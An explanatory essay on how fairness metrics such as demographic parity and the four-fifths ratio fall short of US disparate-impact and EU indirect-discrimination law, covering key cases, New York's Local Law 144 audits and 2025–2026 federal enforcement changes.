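# When fairness and privacy formulas miss the legal and ethical concepts they stand for, and how to check them

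## From a legal or ethical concept to a formula

Computer programs now rank job applicants, score borrowers and criminal defendants, select benefit claims for investigation, and prepare personal records for publication. Discrimination and privacy laws apply to much of this, as does ordinary ethics. But a program cannot directly apply a concept like "discrimination", so computer scientists have spent much of the past two decades writing formulas to stand in for such concepts, which software can check and optimise for.

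A system may satisfy the formula and still break the law, or fail the formula and be lawful. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) write that if an engineer asks what value a fairness metric must take for a system to comply, the answer will usually amount to "it depends".

### From an idea to a number

This section distinguishes four things. The target concept is the legal or ethical idea to be captured, such as indirect discrimination or anonymity. A formal definition is a mathematical statement of when a system counts as fair, private or otherwise compliant. A metric is a number computed from data to measure how far a system meets the definition. The fourth is the quantity that the developer tells the system to maximise or minimise, which may be the metric or something more convenient. Social scientists use the term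 operationalisation for turning an unobservable concept into something measurable. Construct validity is how well the measurement captures the concept.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses socioeconomic status to show how assumptions enter when a concept is turned into a formula. Socioeconomic status is a person's social and economic position relative to other people. Nobody can observe it directly, so the simplest approach is to use income instead. This assumes that $s = i$, where $s$ is status and $i$ is true income. If we also assume that the records contain no errors, then the income on file, $\hat{i}$, equals $i$. Status is then a number in a database, $s = \hat{i}$.

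Each equals sign is an assumption that can fail. An artist with a fortune and a small income has a higher status than $s = i$ implies. The equation also fixes the shape of the relationship for no particular reason. Jacobs and Wallach mention that it could instead be $i = 4s^2$, or that income could be scattered at random around status. They illustrate how $\hat{i} = i$ can fail with Universal Credit, a British benefits system that totalled the wages arriving in a claimant's account over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

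Before anyone writes $s$, someone has to decide what "status" covers, such as whether it includes education, connections or manners. The formula doesn't show this earlier choice. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) makes it a separate step in a newer version of the chain. The process starts from a "background concept", all the meanings that people attach to a word, and narrows it to a "systematized concept" with an explicit definition. Instruments and measurements come only after that. Separating the steps lets people who know nothing about machine learning debate the definition before it is written into code.

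At the end of the chain, suppose a scholarship office builds a model to find the applicants with the lowest $\hat{i}$. The office now assumes that selecting on recorded income selects on status, and will still do so once applicants know the rule. Students from rich families often have tiny incomes, so they rank near the top. Applicants who know the rule and can delay being paid have a reason to do so. Jacobs and Wallach report a similar reaction in American schools. When districts used changes in students' test scores to rate teachers, and sometimes to decide whether to keep them, schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test.

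In practice, the chain may start from the available data rather than the concept. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they choose what a model should predict. They made do with the data they already had and reformulated the problem to fit it.

### Three definitions of fairness on one table

Most formal work on fairness compares groups. A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Its selection rate is the share of its members who receive a favourable decision.

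A hypothetical lender has 200 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. It gives each applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, meant as the probability of repaying, and approves those who score 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 4 |
| Refused, would repay | 10 | 16 |
| Refused, would default | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

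Demographic parity, which many authors call statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. With $\hat{Y}=1$ for approval and $G$ for the group, that is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B).$$

The lender approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails.

Equalised odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. If $Y=1$ means that the applicant would repay, the condition is

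$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B)$$

for both $y=1$ and $y=0$. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 40 of 50 in group A (80%) and 16 of 32 in group B (50%). Among those who would default, it approves 10 of 50 (20%) and 4 of 68 (about 6%). It fails again.

Calibration requires each score to correspond to the same observed outcome rate in every group. Among applicants with a score of 0.8, 40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B would repay, which is 80% in both groups. Among those with a score of 0.2, 10 of 50 in group A and 16 of 80 in group B would repay, which is 20% in both. The lender is therefore calibrated, although it fails two other definitions of fairness on the same 200 people.

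It can't fix this by trying harder. Say it gave group B the error rates of group A, approving 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. It would then approve about 26 good borrowers and 14 bad ones from group B. Only about 65% of its approved borrowers there would repay, so approval would no longer mean the same thing in the two groups, and the selection rates would still differ (39% against 50%). The culprit is the base rate, the share of each group that would repay: 50% in one and 32% in the other. Weerts and colleagues cite the general result that when base rates differ, these definitions cannot hold together. (There are degenerate exceptions, such as a predictor that never makes a mistake.)

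Choosing among the three means taking a position on where the base rates came from. According to Weerts and colleagues, anyone who chooses demographic parity assumes that recorded outcomes should not decide who deserves the benefit, either because the records are wrong or because past injustice shaped the outcomes. Anyone who chooses equalised odds accepts the recorded outcome as a good reason for a difference in who gets the benefit, and so accepts the status quo. Calibration is more about whether a score supports the same belief about people in either group than about who gets the benefit.

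A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so two of the table's four rows would be guesses.

### Disagreement about the concept itself

Two people can agree on every number in that table and still disagree about whether the lender treated group B fairly, and more data wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach call concepts like fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand them in several ways that depend on context and sometimes conflict. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly traces the conflict to differing ethical, political and cultural understandings.

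Equal opportunity is only one understanding of fairness, and the philosopher Richard Arneson distinguishes four versions of it. Jacobs and Wallach think that comparisons of group statistics could capture one or two of them at most. Ideas that rest on some notion of justice, such as repairing a historical wrong, have no obvious place in a formula based only on one system's inputs and outputs.

A formula can also look as if it has settled the disagreement when it has only moved it. Individual fairness, for instance, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. In symbols, for two people $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a decision rule $C$,

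$$D(C(x_1), C(x_2)) \leq L\, d(x_1, x_2),$$

where $D$ is the difference in treatment, $d$ is how different the two people are, and $L$ is a constant. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, everything now hangs on the choice of $d$. Are two applicants with the same grades similar if one of them worked nights through school? Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, recall that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the same complaint about the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment: it stays empty until someone fixes which resemblances matter.

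Measurement is still worthwhile, and Jacobs and Wallach ask only that people say which understanding of a concept they are measuring. They worry about arguments over values that take place in mathematical notation, because the people most affected by a system can't easily join in.

### Why legal concepts resist formulas

Law might seem easier, since a court eventually gives an answer. But the answers don't come from formulas.

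The doctrines that matter most here are disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in the European Union. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group can be unlawful unless its user justifies it. For employment, the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in a case about a cutoff score on a hiring test, quotes the statute's requirement that the practice be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". On indirect discrimination, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, forbids neutral rules that would put people of one origin at "a particular disadvantage", unless they serve a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Other directives do the same for characteristics including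 sex, age and religion. A minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, for example, is a neutral rule that excludes most women.

The directive doesn't say how large a disadvantage must be to count as "particular". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that the omission is deliberate. How serious a disadvantage is depends on the kind of harm, whether a minority suffers it, and whether it reflects a wider injustice in the country concerned, so judges decide case by case, including which groups to compare. They call this "contextual equality". They admit that courts have used contradictory tests as a result, and that a developer can choose whichever metric makes the system look best. Grazioso and colleagues note that two newer EU laws, the data protection regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, don't specify how to measure bias either.

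A table of decisions doesn't contain the facts needed to judge whether a disparity is justified. Whether the lender's 50% and 20% rates are lawful depends on the lender's aim, how well the score predicts repayment, and whether another method would have worked as well with a smaller gap. According to Weerts and colleagues, about the only firm rule in the European test of proportionality is that a decision-maker must use a less discriminatory means if it achieves the same aim.

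A formula is either true or false of a set of data, but a court may have to decide a case without enough evidence to settle the facts, and the outcome then depends on who had to prove what. Under Article 8 of the directive, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The respondent must then prove that there was none. The directive allows claimants to use statistics to raise the presumption but does not require them. American courts also shift the burden between the parties, in three steps. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), claimants generally meet the first step by showing a statistical disparity when an automated system made the decision.

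The law also changes. European judges introduced indirect discrimination in a case about part-time workers without access to a company pension, although the treaty article before them guaranteed only equal pay for women and men. American doctrine is changing now. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, told the federal employment regulator that its reading of disparate impact was unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department's summary of that opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose, a much weaker test than "necessity" suggests. Courts may disagree. But a metric that a company wrote into its software in 2025 would return the same value after the opinion, even though the government's view of what that value implies had changed.

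The technical literature sometimes uses the name of a legal concept for a formula that covers only part of it. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines "disparate impact" as one group's selection rate divided by the other's, with a threshold of 0.8. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and calls the legal doctrine statistical parity "by another name". That is a mistake, or at least a drastic abridgement, because it keeps the first step of a legal argument and drops the justification and the search for alternatives. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes the underlying contrast between machine-learning researchers, who choose a computable metric in advance, and legal compliance, which calls for an evaluation in context.

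### What a formula can establish

A formula is necessary for compliance if every compliant system satisfies it. It is sufficient if every system that satisfies it complies. People often confuse the two. Failing a necessary formula proves a violation, but a system that passes may still be in violation unless the formula is also sufficient.

European law forbids decision rules from using ethnic origin as an input, with only narrow exceptions, so leaving it out is close to a necessary condition. It is far from a sufficient one, as the height rule shows for sex. Privacy formulas raise the same issue. For example, k-anonymity requires every released record to match at least k−1 others on identifying details, and one can ask whether this is necessary for anonymity, sufficient for it, or neither.

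Demographic parity is neither necessary nor sufficient for non-discrimination. It isn't necessary because a practice that puts a group at a disadvantage can still be lawful if it has an objective justification, as *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper adds that a court may find discrimination in a system that looks fair on a given metric, so parity isn't sufficient either. The US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about American law in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state had promoted black candidates at a higher rate than white ones, but the Court held that candidates could still bring a disparate-impact claim over an examination used earlier in the selection process.

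A fairness metric can still serve as evidence. A gap in selection rates can raise a presumption of discrimination and shift the burden of proof, though it does not settle the case by itself. Wachter and colleagues propose a metric for this role, as a standard baseline for courts and developers, and leave its interpretation to judges.

Optimising for the gap in approval rates is riskier than using it as evidence. As evidence, the gap between 50% and 20% prompts someone to ask why it exists. A system instructed to close the gap will do so by whatever method is easiest. The invented lender could reach parity by refusing 30 of the 50 people it now approves in group A. If it picked them at random, about 24 of the 30 would have repaid, and nobody in group B would be better off. It could also reach parity by approving 30 more people in group B, of whom about 24 would default if its scores are right.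 Both policies satisfy demographic parity equally well. Weerts and colleagues warn that some fairness algorithms reduce benefits for the better-off group, as in the first policy, and that European case law tends to favour the opposite approach.

### Four questions

We can ask the same four questions about any concept and the formula paired with it: what does the concept require, what does the formula compute, where do they differ, and what revealed the difference?

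Universal Credit needed a measure of each claimant's monthly earnings, and its formula added up the wages received within a one-month window. That total differs from monthly earnings when two paydays fall in the same window. Human Rights Watch, an outside advocacy group, exposed the problem. Jacobs and Wallach think the developers might have anticipated it if they had checked whether a claimant's measured income stayed the same when the window started on a different day.

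## The four-fifths ratio and disparate impact in the United States

Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply to a company, and it hires 10 of the men and 7 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70. Government investigators began using this ratio in the 1970s to decide which employers to examine more closely. Machine-learning researchers later turned it into a definition of disparate impact, and New York City now requires some employers to publish it. People draw very different conclusions from the ratio in these settings, although they calculate it in nearly the same way.

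### A rule of thumb for investigators

In 1978 four federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the regulator that enforces Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The Guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, federal agencies will generally regard that as evidence of disparate impact. Writing $r_g$ for the selection rate of group $g$, the rule flags the group when

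$$\frac{r_g}{\max_h r_h} < 0.8.$$

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the four-fifths ratio to guidance that California's fair employment commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the number, but according to one account of the drafting, 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted a test of statistical significance, but the consultants who had to enforce the guidance couldn't realistically run one. The ratio was therefore checked first, and employers who passed didn't need a statistical test.

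By 1978 the federal agencies had the same problem on a larger scale. That year the EEOC's chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, spoke of the need to set priorities among investigations that may have numbered 80,000 a year. In questions and answers on the Guidelines, the agencies called the ratio a "rule of thumb" that was "not intended as a legal definition".

The Guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. Two hypothetical employers show why both exceptions are necessary.

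| | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | about 52% |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | less than one in 100 billion |

The last column comes from a significance test. If the small employer's 17 jobs were handed out at random among the 40 applicants, one sex would end up at least three jobs ahead of the other about half the time, so the 0.70 ratio is almost no evidence of how the employer chooses. With one more woman hired, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the employer would have passed. The large employer passes comfortably, but its female applicants got 500 fewer jobs than they would have at the men's rate, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain.

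The ratio also depends on whether we count successes or failures. If 98% of one group and 95% of another pass a screening test, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.97, which looks close to equal. But 2% of the first group and 5% of the second fail, so people in the second group fail two and a half times as often. (Watkins and Chen make the general point but write that swapping the outcomes gives the reciprocal of the ratio. It doesn't: the reciprocal of 0.97 is 1.03.)

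*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) was a similar case, brought by police officers who lost their jobs after a hair drug test. More than 98% of black officers' tests and more than 99% of white officers' tests were negative, so the four-fifths rule would not have flagged a disparity. The federal appeals court relied on statistical significance instead and held that the officers had shown a disparate impact.

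### The rest of the legal test

A disparate-impact claim requires more than a gap in hiring rates. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer must then prove business necessity, for example by showing that a test predicts job performance (National Women's Law Center, *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer*, 2026). If the employer does, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative practice that would meet the employer's needs with less disparate impact but that the employer refuses to adopt.

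Calculating a disparity requires choosing a population to compare against. In an example from Watkins and Chen, the share of women among firefighters serving Brooklyn could be compared with the share of women in Brooklyn, where the firefighters work, or in all of New York City, where the applicants come from. Claimants have lost cases because they chose too broad a population, although courts have accepted general population figures in other cases.

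The next choice is the statistical test. The chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test are both common in court and usually agree. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, however, one expert used Fisher's test and found no significant disparity, while another used chi-squared and found one. When this happens, a judge has to choose between them on the facts. Courts give the four-fifths ratio less weight than either test. Watkins and Chen cite a 2021 federal court decision that an employer could not defeat a claim by satisfying the four-fifths rule.

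The claimant must also connect the disparity to a specific employment practice. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly nonwhite, and its other workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance wasn't enough by itself, because the claimants had to identify the practice responsible for it. Congress reversed another part of the ruling in 1991 but left this requirement in place.

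*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims, illustrates how the employer's justification works. The power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The company therefore lost, although the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. If the requirements had predicted job performance, the same disparity could have been lawful.

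The ratio therefore covers one part of the first step imperfectly. A ratio below 0.8 isn't sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and the Boston case shows that it isn't necessary either.

The four-fifths rule is still reasonable for its original purpose. An investigator with thousands of files and no statistician needs a quick check, and the ratio takes only simple division. A false alarm takes some of the investigator's time, but the legal test is still to come. Missing a large employer like the one in the table does more harm, which is why the exceptions matter. The ratio also measures the size of a gap, which a significance test doesn't. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.8% differ significantly, since a gap that large would occur only about once in 200 times if the underlying rates were equal. But few people would want a regulator to start with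 that case. An investigator with modern software can easily compute both the ratio and a significance test.

### A definition for machine learning

In 2015, Michael Feldman and colleagues published *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, an influential paper on fairness in machine learning. They considered data with a yes-or-no outcome $C$, such as "will hire", and a protected attribute $X$, which is 1 for the majority group and 0 for the minority. By their definition, the data have disparate impact if

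$$\frac{P(C=\text{yes} \mid X=0)}{P(C=\text{yes} \mid X=1)} \leq 0.8.$$

Watkins and Chen find several substantive differences between the four-fifths rule and Feldman and colleagues' definition of disparate impact, although the definition looks like the rule in mathematical notation. The most important is that under the Guidelines, agencies generally consider a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact, while Feldman and colleagues define disparate impact as a low ratio. Their definition also omits the comparison population, the causal link, and the later steps of the legal test.

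The definition also applies to any favourable outcome, while the Guidelines concern hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. The federal rules on fair lending don't mention the four-fifths rule when they address disparate impact. In its manual on Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, the Justice Department warned that the rule doesn't suit every disparity, even in employment.

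A less obvious change is that the 2015 definition divides by the majority group's selection rate instead of the most successful group's. If an employer selects 40% of a majority group and 60% of a minority group, the ratio under the Guidelines is 40/60, or 0.67, and the rule flags the treatment of the majority. The 2015 definition gives 60/40, or 1.5, and flags nothing.

Comparing only two groups can also hide a disparity. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 white applicants, 26 of 50 Asian applicants and 18 of 50 black applicants. The black selection rate is 36% and the highest rate is 52%, so the ratio under the Guidelines is 0.69. If we merge the Asian and black applicants into one "non-white" group, its selection rate is 44%, which is 0.88 of the white rate. The employer then passes the four-fifths test because the high selection rate for Asian applicants offsets the low rate for black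 applicants.

Watkins and Chen show that a formula comparing every group with the most successful one could avoid both problems. They still object to calling the result "disparate impact", since no version of the formula includes the rest of the legal test. Feldman and colleagues did say they adopted the four-fifths threshold for "notational convenience only".

Fairness toolkits, which are software packages that compute fairness metrics for developers, have used the number without that caveat. Watkins and Chen examined seven of them and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. The four with public download counts had more than 600,000 downloads between them by February 2022. One toolkit, Audit-AI, described a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which it never was. Aequitas's documentation also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, such as the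 false-positive rate, and said that a system within the range would pass the audit. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used an equivalent range in a tutorial about medical spending.

Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception, labeling the metric a "selection rate ratio" and providing no suggested threshold. But Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% threshold from IBM's toolkit.

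It is hard to tell how much harm this has done. Download counts don't show how many people used the metric, let alone relied on it as legal advice. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that they have no data on the toolkits' effects, and that it is hard to prove that the 2015 paper caused the metric to spread. They worry that a company could treat a passing ratio as proof of compliance and skip the more expensive work of finding out why a disparity exists and whether a less discriminatory model would meet its needs.

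### When raising the ratio is itself unlawful

A developer who sees a ratio of 0.70 and believes that the law requires 0.80 is likely to change the system to raise the ratio. Under American law, this can be intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court found in a case against the city of New Haven.

In 2003 the city's fire department held written and oral examinations for promotion. On the lieutenant's examination, about 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The ratios to the white pass rate were about 0.54 and 0.34, far below four-fifths. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. Firefighters who had done well, all but one of them white, sued.

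In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that discarding the examination results because of their racial pattern was intentional discrimination, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratios were enough to start a disparate impact claim, but the city would have lost that claim only if the examinations were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. The Court found no strong evidence of either, so the low ratios alone did not justify discarding the results.

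The 2015 paper includes a method for removing disparate impact, and many software toolkits offer it. The method edits the data so that each attribute has the same distribution in every group, while preserving people's order within their group. If a test score of 85 puts a man in the top tenth of the men, and 75 puts a woman in the top tenth of the women, the method gives them both the same score. This can raise the ratio, but a 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, sex or other protected characteristics. A developer who used the method on test scores in a hiring system would be doing more or less what the amendment prohibits. It is less clear how the ban applies to other data in a hiring model.

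Employers may still take disparities into account. The majority in *Ricci* said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. By analogy, a developer who chooses between two equally accurate models before using either seems to face less legal risk than one who changes the results afterwards.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view in its June 2026 opinion, arguing that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But it also accepts that a claimant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an employer who adopts the alternative for its smaller impact seems to be altering the racial balance on purpose, while one who refuses it risks losing a lawsuit.

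### New York's published ratios

New York City instead uses the ratio for disclosure. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

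The city's rules require the auditor to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool selects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. This is closer to the 1978 rule than to the 2015 definition. The city sets no pass mark, however, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied with Local Law 144. (Whether it has complied with Title VII is another matter.)

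Many tools give candidates a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor computes the share of each category that scores above the overall median, then divides it by the share for the category with the highest share. This impact ratio can miss the disparity that matters to candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, then women are interviewed at a quarter of the men's rate.

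The audit omits most of the legal test. It doesn't require evidence that the score predicts job performance, a test of statistical significance, or a search for a less discriminatory tool. It doesn't cover age or disability, and an auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues investigated whether employers publish the ratios at all. They had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

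Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer without a published audit may therefore be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may not use a tool at all, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The study therefore doesn't show that some 95% of these employers were breaking the law.

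Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fairly even-handed, or, as Wright and colleagues suggest, employers with low ratios may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. An employer can see its ratios before making that decision, and one with a ratio of 0.5 has good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. If this explains the pattern, the published ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

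According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city has more power to investigate than students do but has made little use of it. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few rejected candidates can complain, because they would have to know that a tool had scored them and that the employer should have published an audit of it.

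### A change in enforcement

While New York was asking employers to publish the ratio, the federal government was abandoning disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind it. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department also rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations, arguing that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

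The EEOC adopted a national enforcement plan on 4 June 2026 that prioritizes combating intentional discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that she cited the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions and the biases they can contain.

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion five days later. The opinion lowers the standard for business necessity and presumes that selection methods such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. Under the opinion, claimants must also prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and produce an alternative that would serve the employer just as well. The Guidelines require employers to validate a selection method that has a disparate impact, which means using approved technical methods to show that it is related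 to the job. The opinion calls that process "incomprehensible", as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports.

The Office also views disparate impact as constitutional only as a way to detect practices likely to involve intentional discrimination. Under that view, the ratio of 0.70 would be weak evidence of an employer's motives. Investigators had previously treated it as a sign of a barrier that needed justifying.

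*Griggs* is the biggest obstacle to this reading, because the Supreme Court held the power company liable even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. This is a fair point about the company, but the Court didn't base its decision on suspicion of the company's motives. It wrote that Congress had directed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

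Former leaders of the EEOC, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII was never limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 its text has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They accuse the Justice Department of relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, while ignoring how the majority resolved the conflict between disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims. They also reject the presumption that selection methods are job-related, and warn that it would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. The statute's wording supports the critics on the presumption, because it requires the employer to demonstrate job-relatedness.

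Federal agencies have begun to roll back the older rules. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

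The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines in two parts. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that one rule would withdraw the guidance on validating selection methods, with a final version projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. A separate proposal, which must go through public comment, would end the requirement to keep records that allow an analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so its version of the four-fifths rule seems to remain formally in force, even though the agency no longer pursues the claims the rule was meant to help find. Withdrawing it would not, by itself, change how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

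Title VII hasn't changed. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and neither a president nor an agency can repeal it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't bind the courts. Federal agencies are now unlikely to investigate an employer over a ratio of 0.70, but private claimants, such as rejected applicants, can still sue, and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter.

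Such an employer might even be worse off without the Guidelines. The National Law Review points out that rescission would remove an officially approved method for proving that a test is job-related, but the employer would still bear the burden of proof. Courts may keep using the Guidelines' validation principles anyway, since these draw on decades of research and Supreme Court precedent. The National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep their validation records even if the federal government stops requiring them.

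## Fairness metrics and European non-discrimination law

European law has never had a four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which tells national courts how to interpret EU law, has decided indirect-discrimination cases for some forty years without settling on a ratio or percentage. Its test has several steps, and a fairness metric can help with some of them.

### The steps of the test

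| Step | Question for the court | What a metric can add |
|---|---|---|
| Protected ground | Does the law protect this characteristic in this setting? | Nothing |
| Neutral rule | Does the rule avoid using the characteristic or an exact stand-in for it? | How closely an input tracks the characteristic |
| Comparators | Whose treatment should the court compare? | Figures for any groups, once somebody has chosen them |
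| Particular disadvantage | Does the rule burden the group markedly more? | The size of the gap, but not how large is too large |
| Objective justification | Does the rule serve a legitimate aim? | Nothing |
| Proportionality | Does the rule achieve the aim, and would a less harmful one do? | Accuracy, and the gaps that other rules would leave |

Protected grounds vary with the setting. According to Weerts and colleagues, employers may not discriminate by ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, but for goods and services the directives cover only ethnic origin and sex. Neither list includes poverty. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) give the example of a lender that rejects people for using an Android phone. British law, which developed alongside the EU's, doesn't forbid this, because income isn't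 a protected characteristic. Software can compute an approval rate for Android users just as it can for women, whether or not the law protects the group.

Even characteristics listed in the law need interpreting. In *Jyske Finans*, a Danish lender demanded extra identification from a customer born outside the EU. The Court held that a person's country of birth doesn't by itself establish their ethnic origin. A developer who has data only on country of birth may therefore measure a real gap that the directive doesn't cover.

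The second step separates indirect from direct discrimination, which matters because direct discrimination has very few defences. A rule can discriminate directly without mentioning the characteristic. In *Dekker*, the Court treated discrimination against a pregnant woman as direct sex discrimination because pregnancy is inseparable from sex. Statistical accuracy is not a defence. Insurers could charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data until 2012, when a ruling by the Court ended the practice.

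Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is harder to classify. It marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team or an all-women's college. Weerts and colleagues think the Court could treat this as either kind of discrimination, and the selection rates would be the same in both cases. (Amazon says it never used the tool.)

The comparison must cover the same population as the rule. The Court rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the contested rule applied throughout Germany, while a German court accepted figures for Bavaria alone because the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. The result also depends on which groups are compared. Comparing religious with non-religious employees makes an employer's ban on religious dress look fairly even-handed, since many religious people wear nothing distinctive. Comparing employees whose faith requires particular clothing with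 everyone else shows that the ban burdens only the first group.

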